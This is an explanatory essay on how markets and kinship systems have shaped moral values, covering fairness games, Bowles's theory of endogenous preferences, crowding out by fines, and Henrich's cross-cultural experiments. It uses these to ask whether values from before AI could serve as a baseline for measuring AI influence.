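# How markets and family systems have shaped moral values, and whether values from before AI count as uninfluenced

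## The question, and the concepts needed to follow the evidence

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The usual methods collect people's moral judgments once and then treat them as a fixed target, but those judgments are not that stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked several hundred people, in repeated sessions over as much as two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time. A widely used AI system can also change the values it is meant to serve, and after that a good fit between the system and its users is only weak evidence of alignment. One proposed remedy is to measure or limit an AI system's influence against a baseline, meaning a reference state of people's values. The obvious candidate is pre-AI values, those that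 people held, or left in the written record, before AI systems were in wide use. How good a baseline they make depends on what had already shaped them.

Economists, anthropologists and psychologists have studied that matter, mostly without AI in mind, and they often focus on two institutions, markets and kinship systems. In *Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy*, the economist Enke (2025) summarises the idea that morality helps people cooperate in producing and exchanging things, so it adapts when their ways of producing and exchanging change. Enke adds that values also shape the economy, which makes it hard to work out which came first.

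### Four games

Much of the evidence comes from simple experimental games in which people divide real money with someone they cannot identify. Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used three of these games in 15 populations, from foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri, with a day's local wage at stake. The examples below use a stake of $100 to keep the arithmetic simple, and "self-interested" means caring only about one's own money.

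In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money, and the other has no say. Given $100, the dictator might hand over $30 and keep $70, but a self-interested dictator would hand over nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If the proposer offers $20 out of $100, rejecting the offer costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80. A self-interested responder accepts any offer above zero, because even $1 is better than nothing, and a self-interested proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Henrich had responders commit to accepting or rejecting every possible offer, in steps of 10%, before they heard the actual one. This showed which offers each responder would have rejected, not just how they responded to the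 offer they received.

In Fehr and Fischbacher's *Third-party punishment and social norms*, a bystander watches a dictator game and can pay to punish the dictator. In Henrich's version, the bystander starts with $50 and may spend $10 of it to take $30 from the dictator. If the dictator keeps $90 and gives away $10, the dictator, recipient and bystander take home $90, $10 and $50 without punishment, and $60, $10 and $40 with it. The bystander gains nothing by punishing, so a self-interested bystander never pays, and a self-interested dictator who knows this gives nothing.

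In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among everyone, whatever they put in. For the game to be a dilemma, the multiplier must be greater than one but smaller than the number of players (Bartoš and Levely, 2023, *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*). For example, if four players have $10 each and the pot doubles, contributing everything turns $40 into $80, and each player gets $20. If one player contributes nothing, the other three make a pot of $30, which doubles to $60 and pays each player $15. The free rider ends with $25 and the contributors with $15 each. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who put it in, so a self-interested player contributes nothing, and four such players each finish with the $10 they started with.

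Henrich's team found no society in which people played like this, according to a popular account of the work on the economics website Evonomics. It is harder to say what their departures from self-interest mean.

### Preferences, beliefs and norms

In the ultimatum game, an offer of exactly half is not enough to show that the proposer values fairness. The econometrician Manski (2004) showed this with a small calculation in *Measuring Expectations*. Experimental economists had often inferred a concern for fairness from such offers.

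A preference is what a player wants from the outcome. A belief, in this setting, is what the player expects other people to do. Manski imagined one proposer who wants only money and another who cares equally about both players' payoffs (formally, this second proposer maximises the two payoffs multiplied together). He then gave each of them one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance grows with the offer. With $100 to divide, these are their best offers:

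| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Self-interested proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from one half at $0 to certainty at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $100 | $50 | $67 |

The self-interested proposer in the top row thinks an offer of $25 has a 75% chance of being accepted. That makes it worth 0.75 × $75, or $56.25 on average, which is more than the sure $50 from an even split. The self-interested proposer in the middle row thinks the same offer has only a one-in-three chance, so it is worth $25 on average and an even split is better. Both proposers want the same thing, but the second offers twice as much as the first. Four of the six types offer an even split, and an observer could not tell those four apart by their offers.

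One solution is to ask people what they expect others to do. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, ran the ultimatum game with a representative sample of the Dutch population. After the proposers had made their offers, they were asked how many people out of 100 would accept each possible split. Their guesses differed considerably from the actual acceptance rates, so the common assumption among economists that such beliefs are accurate would have been wrong here.

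The dictator game is useful alongside the ultimatum game because it removes the fear of rejection, but social norms can still affect what people give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm rests on a conditional preference. People want to follow the rule provided that others follow it and also think one ought to. So a dictator who hands over $40 may be generous, or may see nothing wrong with keeping all the money and give only because other people would disapprove. Context can change which norms apply even when the payoffs stay the same. Bartoš and Levely cite an experiment in which people contributed more to a public goods game when the instructions presented it as a social event than when they presented it as an investment.

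Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, separate injunctive norms, which concern what people think one ought to do, from descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do. They also warn against inferring norms from behaviour. For example, women in a country may do fewer hours of paid work than men because others disapprove of working mothers, because employers pay women less, or because women value time with their children differently, and the hours could be the same in each case. To show that a norm is involved, a researcher has to measure what people believe others approve of.

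A whole population can misjudge what its members think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. According to Charness, Dimant and colleagues in *Experimental Methods*, the most widely used way to measure norms is a coordination game. People rate how acceptable an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one, which gives them a reason to report what they think the group's view is rather than their own.

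This distinction matters to anyone who wants to use past values as a baseline. Life in a market town might lead people to expect fair dealing from strangers, and to deal fairly in return, without changing what they want. The market would then have changed their beliefs, and perhaps the local norms, but not their preferences. A record of their behavior would not show which of these had changed.

### Relatives, strangers and commerce

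The games mostly concern impersonal prosociality, meaning fairness, honesty and trust towards strangers. Henrich argues that they are suited to studying it because cash and anonymity remove the cues people use with kin, friends and superiors, leaving them with whatever rules their community has for outsiders. This assumes that players believe they are anonymous and do not worry about what the experimenter thinks of them, a concern Henrich acknowledges. A low offer to a stranger also does not prove that a player is stingy in general, because the same person may be generous with relatives.

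Moral universalism means applying the same moral standards to strangers as to relatives and neighbours. Enke (2023), in *Moral Boundaries*, places it at one end of a scale, with particularism at the other, and measures a person's position by how steeply their concern falls as others become more distant. A typical test asks someone to split $100 between a friend and an equally rich stranger. A full universalist gives each $50. Someone who gives the friend $80 is more particularist, but not less moral on this definition, since both give away the same total. Enke describes universalists as good strangers to run into and particularists as good friends to have. Universalism differs from impersonal prosociality, because someone who gives nothing to anybody still treats everyone alike.

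Intensive kinship is a social order built on dense family ties such as clans, cousin marriage and extended households. Enke calls this "tight" kinship and includes unilineal descent, which means tracing family membership through only the father's or only the mother's line. The theory is that people who rely on relatives for work, credit, protection and marriage partners need strong rules of loyalty within the group and have less use for rules about outsiders, while the reverse is true where kinship is loose.

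These distinctions matter partly because researchers have based much of their picture of human nature on people from WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) societies, the subjects of most psychology research. Bartoš and Levely note that most experiments on social preferences used Western university students. If institutions do shape values, we can't assume that results from these students hold for people raised under different institutions.

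The debate over how markets affect morals is much older than the experiments. Doux commerce ("gentle commerce") is the eighteenth-century thesis that trade makes people gentler and more trustworthy. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, traces it through Montesquieu, who wrote that commerce "polishes and softens barbaric ways", and through David Hume and Adam Smith, who credited commerce with spreading industriousness, punctuality and honesty. The mechanism was self-interest more than kindness, since a merchant with a bad reputation loses credit and so has reason to be honest, or at least to appear so. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels thought the opposite, that money was dissolving the bonds of love, family and patriotism. The economic historian Karl Polanyi, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), argued that earlier societies had kept economic life within their social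 obligations, and that treating labour and land as goods for sale destroyed those obligations. Hirschman complains that the two camps developed their theories at great length but almost never engaged with each other.

### Why a correlation can mislead

Suppose researchers find that people in communities with more market integration make fairer offers to strangers. Market integration is how much people depend on buying and selling, often measured as the share of their calories that they buy. Doux commerce would predict this pattern, but so would several other explanations.

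Causation may run in reverse. People who already deal fairly with strangers may trade more successfully, or move to where the trade is. A common cause may also produce both trade and trust. For example, a strong state can build the roads that bring traders and run the courts that make it safe to trust them. In that case, the trust would remain even if the market disappeared.

Shared history can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Ten neighbouring peoples might all have clans and all be wary of outsiders. If all ten descend from one ancestral people, or copied both traits from each other, they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence that clans make people wary. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. Researchers try to limit it by comparing groups within the same region or language family, or by giving less weight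 to related cases.

Assigning the cause at random is the cleanest way to address the first two problems. Researchers can do this with small exposures to markets, as in an experiment Enke describes in which randomly chosen Israelis received money to trade on the stock market. Nobody can randomly assign a clan system or five centuries of church law, so studies of deep history need substitutes for random assignment.

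A natural experiment relies on an accident that affected similar places differently. In one Swiss case that Enke reviews, a noble dynasty died out without an heir, and some municipalities gained self-government hundreds of years before others. The lack of an heir had no obvious connection to how cooperative the local peasants were, so a later difference in cooperation is easier to attribute to self-government. The comparison is unreliable if the places already differed or if the accident changed something else.

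An instrument is a third factor that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. Enke has used nearness to historical trade routes as an instrument for markets. Suppose, as an invented example, that villages near an old route buy 40 percentage points more of their food than villages far from it, and that players there give away 8 percentage points more of the stake in the dictator game. If the route affects giving only through the market, each 10-point increase in the share of food bought raises giving by 2 points. This estimate depends on the route having no other effect on giving, but old trade routes also carried soldiers, missionaries and settlers. Any of them could have changed how people treated strangers, and no statistical test can fully rule that out. Enke says that none of the non-randomised studies of market exposure is airtight.

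Researchers can also hold present-day institutions constant by comparing people who grew up in one country, with the same laws, schools and shops, but whose parents migrated from societies with different kinship systems. If their values differ in line with their parents' origins, the institutions they share cannot explain the gap, and something that families pass down probably does. This is good evidence that values can outlast the setting they came from, but weaker evidence about what produced them there. Migrants are also not a random sample of the society they left, and some may have left because of the kinship ties that researchers are studying.

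## How an economic system can change what people want: Bowles's theory

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that preferences are endogenous, meaning that the institutions people live under partly produce them. He also argued that economists can neither predict nor judge the effects of a policy if they ignore what it does to people's values. Economists have traditionally taken preferences as given, which implies that a market changes what people can buy and at what price, but not what they want. That assumption is old; Thomas Hobbes asked readers to imagine men who sprang out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other.

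Bowles uses "preference" broadly, for any lasting reason a person has for acting, including tastes, values and habits. A shop assistant who is polite only while the boss is watching is responding to an incentive, but if the assistant also becomes more polite at home, the job may have changed a preference. Bowles thinks people mostly acquire preferences unintentionally, the way they acquire an accent.

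### Five channels

Markets can change how people understand a choice, even when the options stay the same. Bowles describes experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, who ran the ultimatum and dictator games in two versions. In the first, chance decided who would propose, and the instructions said to divide $10. In the second, players won the role of proposer in a trivia quiz, and the instructions described the game as an exchange. Offers in both games were significantly smaller in the second, more market-like version. Similarly, custom in Rwanda obliged families to share inherited land, but not purchased land, with relatives who had too little. But these framing effects are weak evidence that preferences have changed. Bowles accepts that a market setting may only bring out selfish behaviour that people were already capable of, and he knew of no evidence that the effect lasts once the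 setting changes.

An economic system can also change people's motivation. Offering a reward can make people less keen to do something they already do for its own sake. William Upton tested this with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Among people with a strong record of giving, those he offered money were substantially less likely to donate than those he offered nothing. Among less committed people, money seemed to help slightly, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Bowles points out that close supervision and imposed deadlines weaken motivation in a similar way. But markets also give people a lot of choice, which could strengthen their motivation.

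Institutions affect norms by determining who deals with whom, how often, and how much they know about each other. Honesty and generosity do well where people meet repeatedly, where they hear how others have behaved, and where honest people mostly deal with each other. An idealized market, in which strangers trade once and part, weakens all of these conditions. In the Peruvian highlands in the early twentieth century, villagers owed their community labour on roads and irrigation. As men left to work in distant mines, they began sending cash instead, and richer peasants who sold their crops far away needed their neighbours less. Eventually nobody could enforce the duty, and it declined. Real markets differ a good deal in how impersonal they are, and a measure of how much people buy and sell does not capture this difference. In Thailand, wholesale buyers of rice could check its quality on the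 spot and traded impersonally, while buyers of raw rubber could not check quality this way, so they relied on sellers they knew and trusted.

People also learn from the tasks they perform. Over three decades, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that men in the United States, Japan and Poland who made their own decisions at work placed more value on self-direction elsewhere, including in their children. Kohn's team followed people over time and found that independent people do choose independent jobs, but that jobs also change personalities. Robert Karasek's Swedish data are perhaps more convincing, because they cover 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

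The last channel is the learning process itself. A comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies found that how a society got its food predicted whether parents trained their children mainly to comply or to assert themselves. Markets played little part in most of those societies, so for the modern case Bowles turns to Ernest Gellner's account of nationalism. Gellner argued that an economy spread over a whole country needs people who can deal with strangers in a standard language, and that families therefore handed their children over to schools. Every child could then copy teachers who were not relatives and who mostly came from, or answered to, the dominant group.

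Bowles admits that few of these effects rest on evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. Kohn's and Karasek's research comes closest, but it concerns what people do in their jobs, which markets only partly determine.

### How a trait spreads

A small model shows how an institution can change a population's values without anyone intending it. Suppose a share *p* of the population deals honestly with strangers even when cheating would pay. In each generation:

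change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)*s*

Here *s* is the advantage of honesty, meaning how many more people take after an honest person than after a dishonest one. It can be positive because honest people do better, or because others copy them more. The term *p*(1 − *p*) makes change fastest when the population is evenly split. Change is slower near either extreme because there are few honest people to copy or few dishonest people left to convert.

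In an example with invented numbers, half the people in each of two populations start out honest. In the first, people trade repeatedly with partners who gossip. Honest people lose 0.1 by passing up chances to cheat but gain 0.3 from extra business, so *s* is 0.2. In the second, strangers trade once and never meet again. Honest people lose the same 0.1 and gain nothing, so *s* is −0.1.

| Generation | Honest share with repeated trade | Honest share with one-off trade |
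|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 38% |
| 10 | 89% | 27% |

Payoffs determine only part of *s*. In the model Bowles uses, people also tend to copy whatever is common, and some people, such as teachers, have more influence. If schools in the second population gave honesty a copying advantage of 0.15, *s* would rise to 0.05, and honesty would spread even though honest traders still earned less.

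Conformity can also make the outcome depend on a population's history. Suppose instead that the copying advantage in the one-off market is 0.4 × (*p* − 0.5), so that it favours whichever trait the majority has. Honesty then gains ground only if more than 75% of people are already honest. Under the same market, a population that starts at 80% becomes steadily more honest and one that starts at 70% becomes steadily less so, which makes it hard to identify a single "effect of markets" on morals.

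The model so far leaves out parents, who usually try to pass on their own values. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, put them in. A parent succeeds in passing on a trait directly with probability *d*, and a higher *d* takes more effort. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult at random. The child of an honest parent therefore turns out honest with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*, and the advantage *s* becomes the difference between the success rates of the two kinds of parent:

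change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* of honest parents − *d* of other parents)

Parents in this model care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. They therefore want their children to share those values. Parents in the majority can put less effort into passing on their values than parents in a small minority, because their children can pick up much of the same values from neighbours.

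For example, suppose the effort costs *d*²/2, and honest parents value having a child like themselves at 0.6, while other parents value it at 0.3. A parent's best choice of *d* is then that value multiplied by the share of the population with the other trait. If 10% of people are honest, honest parents choose 0.54 and the others 0.03, so honesty spreads. If 90% are honest, honest parents choose 0.06 and the others 0.27, so honesty declines. The population settles at two-thirds honest, where both kinds of parent choose 0.2.

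With a fixed *s*, one trait eventually takes over. When parents respond like this, both traits survive. A material advantage for one shifts the balance but doesn't eliminate the other. That fits the survival of ethnic and religious minorities over many generations, which Bisin and Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, give as a main motive for this kind of research. The survival of both traits also means that people's values at any one time may partly reflect an institution that has since disappeared. This result depends on parents being able to make up for an unsympathetic society. If children take on a trait only when their parents and their community agree, the model can end with everyone having the same trait.

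### When a fine weakens a motive

Crowding out happens when a payment or fine weakens the moral motive it ought to reinforce. The best-known example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents often arrived after the four o'clock closing time, so a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

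| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–16 (during it) | Weeks 17–20 (after it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and removing it didn't bring lateness back down. The usual explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation in which nobody's values change. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would do something serious, such as expel their child, if they came late too often. When the manager brought in a small fine, parents could infer that this was the worst she would do, and they would still believe it after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini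 say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

So the most famous case of crowding out may be a change in beliefs rather than preferences. The study also tested only a small, flat fine in six centres in one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In later online survey experiments, respondents who imagined being in the parents' position said a fine would make them late less often, though they might respond differently to a real one.

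In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. They wanted to know whether incentives simply add to people's moral motives, as economists usually assume, or interfere with them.

In one of these experiments, 192 German students played a public goods game, sometimes with a bonus for whoever contributed most. Students who cared only about money would have contributed 25 units without the bonus and 50 with a large one. The actual contributions were 37 and 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the extra amount that students gave for other reasons fell from 12 units to 3. Crowding out often makes an incentive less effective in this way, and only sometimes makes it backfire.

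In about half of the fifty experiments, the incentive may have changed what kind of situation people thought they were in, as when a fine makes lateness seem like something people can buy. In 29%, people may have read the incentive as a sign that whoever imposed it was greedy or did not trust them. In 25%, they may have resented losing some control over their own choices. Only 18% fit the explanation closest to Bowles's theory, that incentives change how people learn their preferences. Some experiments fit more than one explanation.

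Bowles and Polanía-Reyes explain the difference with their own eating habits. Both ate more pasta while living in Italy. If they went back to potatoes or arepas after leaving, living there had changed only their behaviour, but if they kept eating pasta, it had changed their tastes. A laboratory session is too short for much learning of this kind. At most, it can show an effect that outlasts the incentive, and they concede that such effects usually have other possible explanations, as the Haifa one does.

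Incentives can also strengthen moral motives, which economists call crowding in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found it in 31% of the experiments. In one, Colombian villagers played a game about a shared natural resource like those they depended on in real life. With no fine, they took 44% less than purely self-interested players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than self-interested players would have. The fine seems to have increased their restraint by more than its cost alone can explain. Crowding in also appears when players pay to fine free riders, perhaps because a fine from peers expresses the group's disapproval.

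These experiments all involve sharing or cooperation, where people have some moral motive that incentives could crowd out. As Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say, we can learn little from them about shopping or about paying people to clean hotel rooms. Crowding out also does not always mean that governments should use fewer incentives. Hwang and Bowles (2017) identify conditions in which a planner who knows that incentives damage the transmission of values should use them more. For example, if crowding out weakens a subsidy's effect, the subsidy may have to be larger to get the same result.

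### Judging institutions by the preferences they produce

Economists usually judge institutions by how well they satisfy people's preferences. This becomes circular if institutions also help to produce those preferences. In a clan-based village of 100 people, 90 might value loyalty to their relatives above most things, while in a market town of the same size, 90 might value independence. Both groups want to keep living as they do. If each place voted on which way of life to have, each would choose its own by 90 to 10, and a combined vote would be a tie. The votes would measure only how well each place had shaped its people to fit it, and a thorough programme of indoctrination would score higher than either.

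Bowles raised this problem in 1998 without solving it. He wrote that solving it would require confronting the long-standing liberal reluctance to rank some people's ends above others'. Bisin and Verdier likewise say that normative claims about changing preferences are generally difficult to make without a prior ethical standpoint. There are at least three possible replies.

We could judge a change by what people prefer after they have lived with it. This makes sense for someone who learns to enjoy classical music and is glad of it. But this test alone gives the same tie as before, since both the villagers and the townspeople are content. It works better if some people have tried both. If villagers who move to the town want to stay, and townspeople who move to the village want to go home, that counts in favour of the town. If everyone comes to like the place they end up in, this shows only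 that people adapt.

We could instead ask which preferences people want to have. Many smokers want cigarettes and wish they didn't, and a trader who has learned to suspect everyone may regret the change. By this standard, people can criticise what an institution has made of them without an outsider telling them what to value. But upbringing shapes these wishes too. Children may learn to admire independence in the town and to be ashamed of it in the village, so people in both places would learn to approve of the character they were raised to have.

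The remaining option is to use a standard other than preference, such as health or freedom from violence. Bowles mentions blood feuds as a norm that has lasted a very long time while doing great harm. People who grew up with a feud may think revenge is right, but we can still measure the harm by counting deaths. The weakness of this option is that someone has to choose the standard, and that person's values were also shaped by their circumstances.

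Some standards require less agreement than others. In Bisin and Verdier's model, the efforts of the two kinds of parent partly cancel out, so if both cut back by the same amount, the mix of values would develop exactly as before and all the parents would save effort. We can call this an improvement without deciding which values are better. This standard doesn't help much with the village and the town, though, because the disagreement there is about which values people should have. Some standard beyond preference seems hard to avoid in that case, since both of the other replies need a way to tell learning from indoctrination.

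Comparing people's values with those from before AI could likewise show how much they had changed, but not whether the older values were better.

### Do markets use up the morals they depend on?

Markets depend on some virtue. Lenders need most borrowers to tell the truth, and employers need most workers to do their jobs when nobody is looking. If people learn these habits from families and churches, and markets weaken both, then market societies may be undermining habits they need and cannot replace. Bowles (2011), in *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?*, calls this the parasitic liberalism thesis and finds versions of it in Edmund Burke, Alexis de Tocqueville and the sociologist Daniel Bell.

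Bowles builds a model in which the decline in virtue reinforces itself. Markets make people less virtuous, and less virtuous people rely more on markets, because markets work better than families or partnerships when people are selfish. This greater reliance on markets weakens virtue further. The growth of markets also gradually erodes tradition, so people become less virtuous at any given level of market activity. In one version of the model, virtue declines slowly until it reaches a tipping point, then collapses.

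Bowles reasons that if the thesis is right, liberal societies should have less civic virtue than others. He tests this with results from a public goods game that Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran with university students in several countries. After each round, players could pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in their group. Average contributions were 18 units in Boston and 17.7 in Copenhagen, but 6.9 in Riyadh and 5.7 in Athens. Contributions were higher in countries with a stronger rule of law (a correlation of 0.53), more democracy (0.54) and more social equality (0.65). Henrich's research on small-scale societies doesn't fit the thesis either, since people in societies with more exposure to markets tended to make larger offers.

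When players could not punish each other, however, students in Muscat in Oman, Samara in Russia and Dnipropetrovsk in Ukraine contributed more than those in Boston, Nottingham and Zurich, so the students in liberal countries were not simply more generous. The difference came from how players used punishment and responded to it. In the cities where contributions were lower with punishment, players often punished people who had given generously, possibly in revenge for earlier punishments, and free riders mostly did not give more after being punished.

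Bowles suggests that kinship helps explain this. Where lineages discipline their own members, punishment from an outsider may feel like an insult. In liberal societies, people are used to strangers teaching, policing and judging them, so they may take the same punishment as fair criticism. He says nobody has tested this explanation.

Even without it, the comparison counts against the view that liberal societies have already used up their civic virtue. It counts much less against the view that they are still using it up, because a society could have a lot of virtue and be losing it every year, and a single set of experiments would not show the loss. Bowles says the ideal test would follow markets and values over centuries, but the data do not exist.

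Bowles himself thinks that markets probably do crowd out some virtues, but that other liberal institutions, especially the rule of law, make up for it. He gives the example of two traders who get 4 each if both deal honestly and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. A trader who cares only about the payoff should then deal honestly only if the chance that the other is honest is more than two in three. If courts limit the damage so that the victim gets 1 and the cheat gets 2, the required chance falls to one in three. Such a trader who thinks a stranger is as likely to be honest as not would cheat without the courts and deal honestly with them. The courts change only the payoffs in this example, but Bowles thinks that once people can safely trust strangers, habits and norms of trust will tend to follow.

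Bowles does not think this justifies leaving markets alone. A firm that decides to rely more on markets has no reason to consider the long-run effect on other people's values, just as a polluter has no reason to consider the people downstream. If those values help the economy work, some limits on markets would raise output, so even someone who sees no worth in virtue itself would have a reason to support them. Bowles also expects more damage to values where markets are extensive and the institutions that offset them are weak. He finds some support for this in the United States, where people trust each other less than in Sweden and where measures of trust have fallen, unlike in continental Europe. He does not regard this as an adequate test.

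## Fairness games in small-scale societies

If institutions shape preferences, people who live under very different institutions should play the same game differently. But in early studies, university students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played the ultimatum game in much the same way, and their most common offer was half. Then, in 1996, Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who live by slash-and-burn gardening in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% on average, and responders rejected only one of 21 offers.

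A single odd result could have come from something unusual about the experiment. So in 1997 twelve fieldworkers, ten of them anthropologists, met with several economists to redesign the games for remote places where many people could not read. The fieldworkers then ran the games themselves.

### The first project

*'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from 15 societies in 12 countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small-scale farmers. 564 pairs played the ultimatum game, once and anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village of whale hunters. Students' offers usually average between 40 and 45%.

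Refusals also varied. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, though almost half were 30% or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half. In both societies, as in much of Melanesia, a gift creates a debt. The giver may demand repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, and until then the recipient ranks below the giver. People there often refuse large gifts they did not ask for, and players may have treated generous offers the same way.

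Proposers tended to offer more than the amount that would have earned them the most money. The team estimated that amount from the actual refusals. The average offer was higher in every group where they could make this estimate, though in about half of these groups the difference could have been chance. Ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain these offers well, because the Shona of Zimbabwe would have had to value a 50% chance of winning $9 at four cents.

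But the proposers did not know the refusal rates. In six groups, the average offer was slightly above what a self-interested and very pessimistic proposer would have made. So, as Manski warned, we cannot infer a wish to be fair from the offers alone. The team also ran the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, in three of the societies. The Tsimane gave 32%, which was 86% of what they had offered in the ultimatum game. The Orma of Kenya gave 31% (70% of their ultimatum offer) and the Hadza gave 20% (60%). Fear of refusal may therefore explain some of what people offered, but probably not most of it.

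To explain the differences between groups, the team ranked the societies. After a long discussion of what each ranking meant, the fieldworkers stood in a line, compared the society they had studied with their neighbours' societies, and swapped places until nobody wanted to move. One ranking was for "payoffs to cooperation", or how much people gain by working with others outside their immediate family. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane came lowest because each family produces almost everything it needs, while a Lamalera whaling boat needs a crew of a dozen or more. Another ranking was for market integration, which at this stage was only the fieldworkers' judgement of how often people bought and sold. The Orma ranked high because they often traded livestock and worked for wages, and the Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared.

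The market ranking correlated so closely with settlement size and political complexity that the team averaged the three into a single market index. On average, offers were 2.1 percentage points higher for each step up the cooperation ranking and 1.2 points higher for each step up the market index. The table applies these two figures to ten of the groups.

| Group | Cooperation rank | Market index | Predicted offer | Actual average offer |
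|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Torguud (Mongolian herders) | 2 | 9 | 41% | 35% |
| Tsimane | 1 | 2.75 | 32% | 37% |
| Gnau | 3 | 5 | 38% | 38% |
| Au | 3 | 4.75 | 38% | 43% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |

Together, the two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between groups. The team's first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), had put the figure at 68%. It used the market ranking on its own and slightly different numbers for some groups. With so few societies, choices like these can change the figure a lot.

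The rankings were subjective, and the direction of cause was uncertain. In *Overview and Synthesis* (2004), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues explain that they had to assume the behaviour in the games had not produced the features they ranked. Their example of how this could go wrong is privacy, which they also ranked. Societies with strong sharing rules often eat in public so that everyone can see who gets what. A researcher might conclude that a lack of privacy makes people generous, when the sharing rules came first. The behaviour could likewise have come before the markets, and the team knew of nothing in these societies' histories that could serve as an instrumental variable to test this.

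### The second project

For the second round, whose main results came out in 2010, the team returned to five of its earlier populations and added ten new ones, for a total of 2,148 people. Henrich replaced the fieldworkers' ranking of market integration with the average share of calories that households in each community bought. The Hadza bought none of their food, the Tsimane 7%, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa 21%, the Orma 72%, and people in Accra and rural Missouri all of it.

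The team also recorded the size of each community and whether each player followed a world religion, defined as Islam or Christianity. Henrich suspected that these religions had spread partly because they encouraged fair dealing beyond the local group, perhaps through the threat of hell and shared rituals.

The table shows the estimates for a stake of $100. The first column of results compares a community that buys 20% of its food with one that buys 80%. The second compares followers of a world religion with everyone else. Both control for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

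| Game | Extra offered in the community that buys more food | Extra offered by followers of a world religion |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | $10 | $6 |
| Ultimatum game | $6 | $10 |
| Dictator game with a bystander who can punish | $7 | less than $1 |

The predicted dictator offer is about $23 higher in a community that buys all its food and has a world religion than in one that buys no food and has a local religion. That difference is about as large as the gap between the lowest and highest actual averages among the 15 populations, $26 and $47.

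Market integration alone accounted for 52% of the variation in average dictator offers between populations, or 71% without the Au, who bought only 1% of their food but again gave much more than that would suggest. Because the Au had been so unusual the first time, the team had added a second New Guinea people, the Sursurunga, who were generous too. But all the measured factors together explained only about a tenth of the differences between individual dictators, so taking a community's average as a record of its values would miss most of the disagreement within it.

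The finding on religion is weaker. Almost nine in ten players followed a world religion, and the rest came from a few places. When Henrich allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, while the effect of markets remained.

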